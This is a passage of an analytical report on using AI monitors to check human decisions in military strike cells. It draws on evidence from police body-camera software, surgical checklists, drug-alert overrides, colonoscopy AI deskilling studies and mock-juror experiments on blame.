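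The time-out scores are the most useful ones for anyone designing a strike monitor. Teams did the time-out every time but scored only 61 per cent for how well they did it. A monitor that checked only compliance would have given the hospital a perfect score. A strike cell could rush through the question of proportionality in the same way, and a program would have to assess the discussion itself to detect this.

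Professionals may not notice when they depart from procedure. Grantcharov told Stanford Medicine (2022) that clinicians often overestimate their own compliance, which is a good reason to record teams instead of relying on what their members report.

Surgeons and nurses have understandable reasons to object to being recorded. The recorder picks up private conversation and jokes along with the checklist, and a patient's lawyer could try to obtain the recording after an operation goes wrong. A jury might take a surgeon's racing heart before a mistake as a sign of panic, although it could equally mean that the surgeon had spotted the danger. But the recording could also clear a surgeon whom a patient had wrongly accused.

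### AI that listens to police patrols

Police body cameras are the closest civilian case, because the people under review carry guns. Michael White of Arizona State University said in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that police, prosecutors and communities can often review less than 5 per cent of the footage. In November 2026, R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* still described most footage as never watched. It reported that the US Department of Justice had awarded Spokane County, in Washington state, almost $1 million for software that flags arrests, pursuits and uses of force.

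The best-studied product comes from Truleo, a Chicago company. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024), such programs use speech recognition to turn the audio into a rough transcript, correct it with language software, and search the text for words and patterns. Truleo doesn't analyse the video. Supervisors choose what it flags, such as threats, frisks or a muted camera, and receive a message when it finds one. It also scores each encounter for professionalism.

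A rival product from the Dallas company Polis Solutions started out in military research. ProPublica reports that the company trained its software on videos from a Pentagon project nicknamed "Good Stranger", which studied how soldiers could keep encounters with civilians from escalating in places such as a crowded Baghdad market.

### What the trials found

Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina led an experiment that compared officers under Truleo review with control groups at the police department in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. In Aurora, incidents of profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57 per cent among 220 officers over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reports that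 "highly professional" behaviour nearly doubled in Richland among monitored deputies who could see and respond to the program's assessments.

Adams reported that bad conduct became rarer in Aurora and that very good conduct became more common in Richland. These effects are large, but he did not say that either agency had improved on both measures. Both results also concern how officers talk, and an officer can be polite while using unlawful force.

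*AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports a second trial, which did measure use of force. Researchers randomly assigned officers in two Arizona departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, to work with or without Truleo for six months. Officers with Truleo earned more ratings of high professionalism in both departments, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. When the researchers combined the departments, it fell significantly in some of their models, but that result depended on whether they corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

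The correction is needed because a researcher who tests many outcomes will probably find a "significant" one by luck. The Arizona researchers list six kinds of outcome, from use of force to traffic citations, in two departments. If Truleo had no effect at all and each of those 12 tests had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false result, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 per cent

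The fall in force may still be real, since it is hard to detect an effect in small departments even when a program works. Truleo reports a more impressive result, a 36 per cent drop in uses of force in Alameda, California, but the company is assessing its own product.

Officers can also game Truleo's measure of professionalism. Adams told NHPR that Truleo follows a formula in which, for example, an officer earns points for using more than 25 words to explain something. Some officers said they were deliberately playing to its rules. In Arizona, Truleo itself produced the professionalism ratings, so an officer who learned what the program rewarded would have raised the result of the trial. Adams wondered whether this matters if officers end up explaining themselves to the public. For a driver at a traffic stop it may not, because a 30-word explanation is usually better than none, whatever the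 officer's motive. It would matter a great deal in a strike cell, where an analyst who learned that the program rewarded 25 words on proportionality could paste the same 25 into every file without any benefit to the people living near the target.

### Departments that dropped the software

Vallejo, California, hired Truleo in 2021 under Shawny Williams, a police chief who wanted to reform his department. Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure, Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023) describes what followed. The officers' union passed a vote of no confidence in Williams, and in January 2022 its lawyers demanded that he stop using the software, which he had introduced without consulting the union. By October, the program had flagged incidents that supervisors had not reviewed. Williams resigned, and his successor, Jason Ta, cancelled the contract about a month after taking over.

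A Truleo employee told a civil rights lawyer that Ta did so because the program had begun to reveal unprofessional behaviour. The company had just lost a customer, so its account needs some caution, but emails confirm that the union opposed the program and that supervisors had not read the incidents it flagged.

Seattle's cancellation attracted more suspicion. The police department renewed its contract for analysing body-camera video in January 2023, after a two-year trial, then cancelled it on 7 February. Between the two decisions, on 23 January, an officer driving at 74 miles per hour struck and killed Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old pedestrian. The police union's vice-president, Daniel Auderer, then laughed about her death on the phone to the union's president and said she had "limited value", which his own camera recorded. The union says he was mocking how lawyers would argue. Carter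 reports in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny* that officials and campaigners found the timing suspicious.

There is an innocent explanation for the date. News stories on 30 January and 3 February had publicised the software, and the union complained that the department was "spying" on officers. The department blamed labour concerns and a lack of interest from the city council. Accounts differ on who found the recording. MIT Technology Review writes that Truleo had flagged it, while Carter says a police employee found it months later while going through audio for the investigation. They may both be right, which would mean that nobody acted on Truleo's alert.

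Aurora did not renew its contract in March 2024 either, even though unprofessional language had fallen by more than half. The Denver Post's summary gives no reason, so the decision should not be counted as a victory for officers who objected.

Truleo's co-founder, Anthony Tassone, blames the failures in Vallejo and Seattle on chiefs who never met with the union. He has a commercial interest in that explanation, but the airlines' experience supports it, since pilots' unions helped write the terms of flight data monitoring and supply its gatekeepers. The president of Seattle's union said he did not oppose the software itself and wanted to negotiate how the department used it. Some police chiefs try to win officers over with praise. Alameda's chief uses Truleo to find officers who stayed calm while someone swore at them, and sends those officers compliments.

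### Learning or discipline

Philadelphia's police department barred supervisors from disciplining officers over anything found in a spot check of video. ProPublica reports that the police union had pushed for the rule. The rule resembles the protection given to pilots, but Hans Menos, the former head of the city's civilian oversight body, called such a limit worse than not requiring officers to use cameras at all.

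His judgement is too harsh if the spot checks improve training, but he is right that police work differs from flying. A steeply banked turn seldom hurts anyone, and passengers mainly want the next flight to be safer. An officer on video may already have injured someone who wants redress. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, so an airline can rely on them to care about the result even without the threat of punishment, whereas a police officer who beats a suspect bears much less of the risk.

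Victims of misconduct can benefit when someone outside the organisation searches the recordings. In Wisconsin, a defence lawyer, Jessa Nicholson Goetz, received 40 hours of police video before a trial. She ran some of it through JusticeText, a transcription program for defence lawyers, and found an investigator telling a prosecution witness that he was speaking vaguely because he did not want something "on record". The investigator's own department had the same video and could have searched it. According to MIT Technology Review, the judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that the investigator's actions had irreparably harmed the defence.

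Such access is rare. Tassone told ProPublica that the vast majority of Truleo's customers refuse to publish what the software finds. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo by legal scholars at Vanderbilt and New York University, argues that the public should own the footage as "civic data" and that independent researchers should test the claimed benefits. Public ownership would help people whom the police have wronged, but it would need strict privacy rules because the cameras film people in crisis.

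Officers who fear punishment can also record less. Some switch the camera off or claim they forgot to switch it on, and MIT Technology Review reports that departments often refuse to discipline them for it. Ruling out discipline for what the recordings show removes much of the motive, which is the strongest argument for Philadelphia's rule. A department could get part of the same benefit by punishing officers more strictly for gaps in their recordings than for honest mistakes the recordings show.

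### Logs from a strike cell

The UK government's *RA1208 Issue 2* already requires British military aviation to run flight data monitoring on every aircraft type that has a flight data recorder. The data shows how the crew flew, but not why someone chose a target.

A strike-cell log would hold the video, messages, list searches and approvals behind each attack. A force could use it as airlines use flight data, to find patterns that can't be seen in any single file. If one unit keeps approving strikes based on outdated pictures, its staff may need training, but if every unit does, the force probably isn't collecting enough new pictures, and punishing analysts would not help.

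The airlines' immunity is harder to apply to strike logs. A log may contain evidence of a war crime, and the Geneva Conventions oblige states to seek out and prosecute people who commit grave breaches. A force therefore can't promise its staff that prosecutors will never see the log. It can only limit who else sees the log and for what purpose.

The US airline exception for "criminal or deliberate acts" would also be too narrow for some strikes. U.S. Central Command treated the Kunduz attack as unintentional, but investigators found that the conduct of 16 people might warrant discipline. If the log had been protected like a pilot's data, commanders could not have used it to reprimand people for conduct that was neither criminal nor deliberate, though they could still have relied on interviews. The British exception for gross negligence would have let commanders use the log in more cases.

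One workable division would borrow from both countries' rules:

| What the log shows | Who sees the names | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| A missed step, with nobody harmed | A gatekeeper | Training or a better procedure |
| The same missed step again and again | The gatekeeper, then the commander | Retraining or a different job |
| A strike that may have killed civilians | An investigator outside the unit | An account for the families, compensation, discipline for gross negligence |
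| Signs of a deliberate or reckless attack | A prosecutor | A criminal case |

US service members can't form a union, so the force would need another way to choose the gatekeeper. Crews could elect someone they trust who has done the job.

Under the third row, a civilian death would expose the log to investigators, which gives the unit a reason not to look for dead civilians. Opening the log should therefore not depend on the unit's own report. A credible outside report, such as a list of named victims from Airwars or a call from Doctors Without Borders, should be enough. The investigator needs to be outside the unit for the same reason that Arkin's reporting robot would need to bypass the commander.

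Staff might also move the awkward part of a discussion to a telephone or a corridor, as the Wisconsin investigator tried to do by speaking vaguely. Software can't recover that conversation, but it can detect that a team approved a target with no recorded discussion and log that as an exceedance.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Most strike logs would be classified, so a family in Kabul could not hire a lawyer to search one as Nicholson Goetz searched the police video. In aviation, the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) keeps even the data that airlines share with the regulator from the public, but after a crash, air safety investigators publish what the recorders show, as the BFU did almost second by second for Überlingen. After a strike that killed civilians, a force could likewise have an investigator with full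 clearance publish the sequence of decisions without the sources or sensor details. For all other strikes, it could publish totals from which an enemy would learn very little, such as how many attacks in a quarter went ahead without a check of the current no-strike list.

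## Hospitals: checklists, ignored alerts and lost skill

A log from a strike cell can show whether staff completed every step, but this only matters if completing the steps saves lives. Hospitals have tested whether using the surgical safety checklist saves lives. For decades they have also used software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and some now use AI that points out growths in the bowel. Their experience helps to predict how people in a strike cell would behave if a program checked their work.

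### Two checklist studies

The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items. Before the anaesthetic, the team confirms the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics needed to prevent infection. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no sponge or needle is missing.

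Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell by almost half, and hospitals around the world adopted the checklist.

The Canadian province of Ontario made its hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before the change with three months after it in 101 hospitals. The hospitals performed more than 200,000 procedures across the two periods.

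| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Compliance with the checklist | Teams took all six measured steps for 57% of patients | Hospitals reported 98% or more |

Neither Ontario change was statistically significant. The checklist may still have saved some lives there, since a fall of 0.06 percentage points among 106,370 patients would mean about 64 fewer deaths. But with so many patients, Urbach and colleagues would almost certainly have detected a fall as large as the one reported in 2009.

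### Why the results differ

Ontario's compliance figure probably overstates what its surgical teams did. Each hospital reported its own figure, usually through a coordinator such as an operating-room nurse, and knew that the ministry would publish it. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, researchers watched video of 45 gynaecological operations and found that teams had completed 47 per cent of the checklist items, while the patients' electronic records showed 89 per cent as completed. In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, 93 per cent of patients' charts contained the checklist form, but only 22 per cent of the forms were complete.

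Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use of the checklist may explain their result. They cite a Dutch hospital where the odds of death fell only among patients whose team had completed the whole checklist. Emergencies explain part of that difference, because teams are then more likely to skip items and patients are more likely to die.

The eight hospitals also had more help than Ontario's. Each had a local project leader and the support of its management, and the researchers first told each one where its care was weak. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort.

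The checklist may also do less than the 2009 result suggests. Neither study had a control group, and staff at the eight hospitals knew that researchers were studying them, which often makes people work better (the Hawthorne effect). Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, since about 60 per cent were outpatients and one in five procedures was on the eye. Lower risk can't be the whole explanation, because deaths among Ontario's emergency patients fell only from 4.5 to 4.1 per cent, which could be chance.

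Later research hasn't settled the matter. A review of 25 studies has the title *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*.

### A perfect score and a bad one

The 2009 results for individual hospitals show why it is risky to judge a strike cell by its compliance. At one hospital, teams took all six measured steps for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist, yet the complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Unless the improvement was luck, something the researchers didn't measure must have helped, such as better communication.

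At another hospital, teams never took all six steps for any patient, before or after the checklist was introduced, so a monitor that counted only complete files would have scored the hospital at zero both times. Yet its complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent, the largest improvement at any of the hospitals. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and far fewer wounds became infected.

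A strike monitor should therefore give more weight to the steps that prevent the most harm. A missing search of the no-strike list matters more than a missing signature on a file that two officers have already approved. The monitor should also run checks itself where it can, because an analyst can tick a box marked "no-strike list searched" without searching, just as a nurse can tick "antibiotics given" without giving them. It cannot do this for proportionality, where it still has to rely on the officer's word. A force that published its compliance rate but not its civilian casualties could report 99 per cent compliance every year while killing as many civilians as before.

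### Alerts that doctors dismiss

When a doctor enters a prescription, software can compare it with the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function. If it finds a conflict, it displays an alert, and the doctor changes the order or overrides the alert. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review of earlier studies, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts.

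Many of those overrides were sensible. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, analysed about 157,000 alerts and found that clinicians overrode 53 per cent of them. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged about 53 per cent of them appropriate.

The override rate alone is a poor measure of whether a type of alert is useful. Clinicians overrode a little under 80 per cent of both allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts. But 92 per cent of the allergy overrides were appropriate, for example because the patient had taken the drug before without harm, compared with only 12 per cent of the kidney-function overrides. A force that logged overrides of its strike monitor would likewise have to examine each case, because officers who dismiss alerts about listed buildings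 may know that the enemy has moved in, or may have stopped reading the alerts.

People who see too many useless alerts start to ignore the useful ones too, a problem known as alert fatigue. One remedy is to interrupt people less. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals whose software used the same list of dangerous drug combinations. One hospital displayed all its alerts the same way, and clinicians accepted 10 per cent of them. The other sorted alerts by severity and interrupted clinicians only for the more serious ones, and clinicians there accepted 29 per cent.

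Clinicians accepted 34 per cent of alerts about the most dangerous combinations at the first hospital and 100 per cent at the hospital that sorted its alerts. But that hospital's software blocked those orders, so the 100 per cent rate is evidence that blocking works, not that clinicians read the alerts. The comparison also did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm.

Blocking an order can hurt patients too. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial of an alert that was very hard to override. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make it cause bleeding. Clinicians gave up the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. The researchers ended the trial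 early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

These trials support a hold only for a short list of grave errors, with a quick way for a named officer to override it. Less serious findings, such as a listed market near the edge of the hazard area, could appear at the side of the screen without interrupting anyone.

### Polish endoscopists with the AI switched off

Alert fatigue comes from a program that is wrong too often, but people may stop looking for themselves when a program is usually right. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

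In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. For a separate trial, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

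The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, but they found them in 145. With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is more than 22.4 per cent but no better than the same doctors had done before they had AI.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The mammogram readers resemble the staff who expected Maven to catch outdated records.

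The drop in Poland may have other causes. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took, which would have helped test this. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

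The later patients also included more men, who have more adenomas, but were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. It was largest at the centres with the highest rates beforehand, as one would expect if those centres' rates had been high by chance in the earlier three months.

The average number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination also did not decline. The doctors may mainly have missed smaller growths, but advanced ones were too rare in the study to be sure.

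### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested 13 Norwegian doctors across 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

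| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more while the AI was on, but their later rate was no better than their initial rate after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, so neither group had clearly gained or lost skill.

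This weakens the Polish finding but doesn't refute it. The statistical uncertainty for the experienced Norwegian doctors allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish doctors were also switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after the AI is gone.

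*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital where half the rooms had AI. It found no decline in detection over three years in the rooms without AI, and doctors with high detection rates continued to improve. The doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

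A strike cell would be more like the Polish centres than the Norwegian clinics, because its monitor would work for most strikes and be unavailable for some. The Polish doctors could see whether the AI was on, since it marked growths on their screen, yet they found less without it. So a light showing that the monitor is off may not be enough to make operators look as carefully as they once did.

### The deskilling argument for strike cells

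The argument against giving a strike cell a monitor has four premises: the monitor is reliable enough for operators to rely on, they therefore check less themselves, their skill fades as a result, and the monitor is then absent or wrong in a strike where that skill would have saved lives.

A program that checks targets against a no-strike list could be very reliable, and operators would be right to rely on it, since nobody needs to stay good at searching a database by hand. A program that monitors proportionality would be much less reliable, so operators should trust it less. But operators who come to trust the list check may also trust the program to catch problems it doesn't check for, such as a school missing from the list.

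Operators would very likely check less. The experiments on eye movements and mammograms suggest this, and checking less is a reasonable way to save effort. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that it can even be good. When a tool takes over part of a task, people can give more attention to other parts, which the letter calls skill reallocation. An analyst who no longer has to compare coordinates could spend longer asking who is in the building. But someone has to protect that time, because during the first day at Minab, a commander with a thousand targets would probably have used it to approve more of them.

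The claim that skill fades has the weakest support. People can check less on a given day without losing the ability to check, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results. In their reply to the letter, the Polish researchers point to pilots whose manual flying deteriorated with heavy use of automation, but they describe their own work as hypothesis-generating. Skills can also decline without any monitor, as Jack Shanahan thinks they did in the US targeting profession well before Minab.

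Analysts in a strike cell also get less feedback on their judgments than endoscopists do. A laboratory examines the growths an endoscopist removes, so the doctor learns which ones were adenomas. Analysts often never find out whether a person they assessed was a fighter, so some of them may never have acquired the skill that a monitor might erode.

A monitor is also likely to fail when people need it most, and one could easily have failed at Kunduz. An enemy could cause such failures on purpose by jamming communications.

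Even if all four premises hold, a monitor can still save lives overall. Suppose that staff without one catch 80 per cent of serious errors, and that after a year of relying on a monitor they catch only 60 per cent. The monitor, when it is running, catches 90 per cent of the detectable errors that staff miss. Out of 1,000 errors, staff without a monitor would miss 200. With it, the number that get through depends on the type of error and how often the monitor works:

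| Situation | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Staff alone, before the monitor | 200 |
| Monitor can detect the error and runs 95% of the time | 58 |
| Monitor can detect the error but runs 50% of the time | 220 |
| Monitor cannot detect the error | 400 |

In the best case, the force misses far fewer errors even though its staff have become worse at finding them. If the monitor works only half the time, slightly more errors get through than without it. For errors it can't detect, such as the Kabul strike cell's belief about Ahmadi, the number that get through doubles. Deskilling is therefore a good reason to find out whether a reliable lookup makes people less careful about identification, but not a good reason to reject it.

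### Losing the habit of moral judgement

The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a moral version of the argument in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). People learn to judge well by making difficult moral decisions and living with the results. If machines take over those decisions, soldiers may lose the practice that good judgement needs. Vallor writes about autonomous systems, but the point also applies to monitors.

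Houston Cantwell decided not to bomb the buildings in Afghanistan, although the rules allowed it. Pilots could lose that kind of judgment. A pilot who had spent ten years treating the lack of a warning as permission might never ask himself who was in the houses.

The strongest objection is that armies already replace judgement with rules. The casualty limits in Gaza did this without any monitoring software. If officers already apply a numerical limit instead of asking whether the deaths are justified, software that enforces the limit removes little more judgement. It could still make the habit harder to break, because to an officer it would look like a second opinion supporting the rule.

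A monitor could also give officers more practice. It could require the approving officer to write down the reason for accepting the expected deaths, though officers could still paste in the same reason every time. A month later, it could show the officer the case again, with what is known about who died. Most officers now get little such feedback.

Moral deskilling is hard to test because no laboratory can confirm that four deaths were too many in the way it can confirm that a growth was an adenoma. Researchers could give officers invented cases before and after a year with a monitor and see whether they noticed fewer of the morally important facts, such as that the courier's motorcycle would be on an empty road by morning. This would measure attention rather than wisdom, but a loss of attention would still be serious.

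### Showing the result after the decision

A common reply to the deskilling argument is that the monitor should show its findings only after the operator has decided. The analyst identifies the building, estimates the harm and enters a recommendation before seeing them, and so stays in practice by doing the whole job every time.

Such a design would also measure unaided skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately. A force could do the same without switching off its strike monitor if the monitor stored each analyst's first answer. If those answers became less accurate, the force would see that its analysts were losing skill before the monitor broke down.

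But the mammogram experiment seriously weakens this reply. Those doctors detected less because they expected help, and an analyst who knows that a program will check the answer afterwards has the same reason to relax, even if the result appears much later. The colonoscopy studies can't settle the question, because the AI in them marks growths while the doctor is still looking.

People who commit to an answer may then defend it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. An analyst who records a judgement first is therefore less likely to accept a wrong warning, but also less likely to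 accept a correct one. The Kunduz crew had already chosen the hospital as their target when the coordinates contradicted them, and they did not change their minds.

On questions of judgement, such as whether a man's route is suspicious, it is therefore better to ask for the analyst's answer before showing the program's. The program's answer then can't influence the analyst's first answer. This order probably slows the loss of skill but can't be relied on to prevent it, and someone has to review the first answers and tell analysts how they are doing.

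### Delays and drills

Another design makes people wait before they see the program's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of making people think before accepting advice from AI, including a delay and a requirement to answer first. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were immediately shown the advice and an explanation. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most. The experiment was short and didn't test whether the designs helped people keep a skill for longer.

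If a strike cell's program detects that the aimpoint is on a hospital, it must tell the crew immediately, even if they would have learned something by finding out for themselves. In a planned strike, where the analyst has hours, the force could delay the program's second opinion on the target's identity while still showing every match with the no-strike list immediately.

The most obvious remedy is to drill without the monitor. Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation. Routine work without AI doesn't seem to be enough, because the Polish doctors did about half of their examinations without it and their detection rate still fell. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

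A drill can offer a known answer and prompt feedback, which ordinary days without AI don't. Staff could work through recordings of past strikes, some sound and some with a hidden error, such as a wall that has appeared around a school, a second white car or a child in a courtyard. An instructor would then show them what they had missed. Simulation is also safer than training staff by switching the monitor off during real strikes, which would put civilians at risk.

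The drills would have to include errors that the monitor can't detect, since its users have no other protection against those. They should also include the monitor failing halfway through an urgent case, so that crews learn to radio headquarters and ask for the no-strike search.

All this takes staff time, which a force may have bought the monitor to save. If each of 50 analysts spends half a day a month on drills, the force loses about 25 working days a month, slightly more than one full-time post. A well-staffed command could easily spare that time, but it is more than the whole civilian-harm team at U.S. Central Command could have worked before Minab, when the team had shrunk to one person.

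## Who is blamed when the monitor and the human disagree

An officer approves a missile strike on a building that staff believe is a weapons store. It is a clinic, and 12 people die. What an AI monitor did beforehand will affect how the public, a court and the officer's superiors judge the decision.

| Before the strike | Who will probably get the blame | Who deserves it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor warned of a clinic and the officer overrode it | The officer | The officer, if the warning was clear and there was time to check it. If most such warnings were false, also whoever left the monitor in that state |
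| The monitor passed the strike | Nobody in particular, or "the AI" | Whoever left the clinic off the list or put the monitor into service untested, and the officer if other evidence pointed to a clinic |
| Someone had switched the monitor off | Whoever switched it off | That person, unless they had a good reason, and any commander who knew and did nothing |
| The force never installed one | The officer and the analysts, as now | Also the leaders, if they turned down a cheap check that works |

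An officer who overrides the monitor isn't always careless. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned strikes would hit a protected site by mistake, and that the monitor detects 9 of them and gives false alarms about 20 of the other 990. Its warnings are then correct 9 times in 29, or 31 per cent of the time. That is far too often to ignore, but an officer who investigates and then overrides will usually be right. Only 1 of the 971 strikes that the monitor passes would hit a protected site, so trusting a pass is also reasonable, provided the monitor checks for that kind of error.

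A decision not to install a monitor leaves no entry in any log, so investigators may never consider it. The leaders who made that decision had months to think, while the officer may have had only minutes. The leaders deserve blame only if a useful monitor was available. Before the Kunduz strike in 2015, nobody could fairly have expected the US headquarters at Bagram to have software that interpreted a battle, but a program that compared coordinates with a no-strike list would have been simple to build.

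### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

The best evidence about the first two rows comes from medicine. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other he missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after delayed treatment (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

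The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the other four, an AI system either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either learned the system's error rate or did not. These are some of the results for the brain bleed:

| Version | Mock jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
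| The AI missed it too, and jurors knew its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

If the researchers divided participants evenly between the cases and versions, each group had about 130 people. At that size, the drop from 56 to 50 per cent could easily be chance, but the rise to nearly 75 per cent probably is not. Bernstein calls the rise a possible "AI penalty". The penalty for contradicting a correct AI is therefore better established than any protection gained by agreeing with a wrong one.

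The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. In the invented strike example, it would be 1 in 971. Jurors may have reasoned that a bleed missed by a usually reliable system must have been hard to see. Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI "gets everything perfect" and become more sympathetic to doctors who contradict it once they learn that it makes mistakes. An officer who overrode a warning would want the court to know a different figure, the share of warnings that are false, which was 69 per cent in the same example.

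Some of the penalty is fair, because a doctor who has seen a warning has more reason to look again. Hindsight probably increases the penalty, though. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it themselves and struggle to forgive an expert for missing it. A strike log could have the same effect if a court sees one alert without the other 28 from that month.

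Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found. Nearly 75 per cent found that he had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent if he had also read it beforehand. An officer who records an identification before seeing the monitor's result might therefore look more careful to a court, even if the decision is the same.

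Courts judging a strike would differ from these jurors. A malpractice juror asks whether the doctor was careful enough, but most war crimes require proof of what the accused knew or intended. In addition, a US court-martial panel consists of service members, who may have more sympathy for someone deciding under fire.

Experiments with military scenarios have tested arrangements other than monitoring. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of the US public. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone operator less the more autonomy the machine had. A monitor leaves the decision to a person, so this finding gives little reason to expect leniency toward an officer who overrides it.

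Another experiment, summarised in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, suggests that people can also be blamed for cancelling a strike. A drone pilot could either launch a strike to prevent a terrorist attack, endangering a child, or cancel the strike and risk the attack. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but blamed an AI about equally for either choice. An officer who cancels a strike because of a monitor's warning might be blamed in the same way if the suspect later bombs a market. But no monitor warned the pilot in this experiment, and a documented warning might have made cancelling easier to defend.

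### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed when a complex automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

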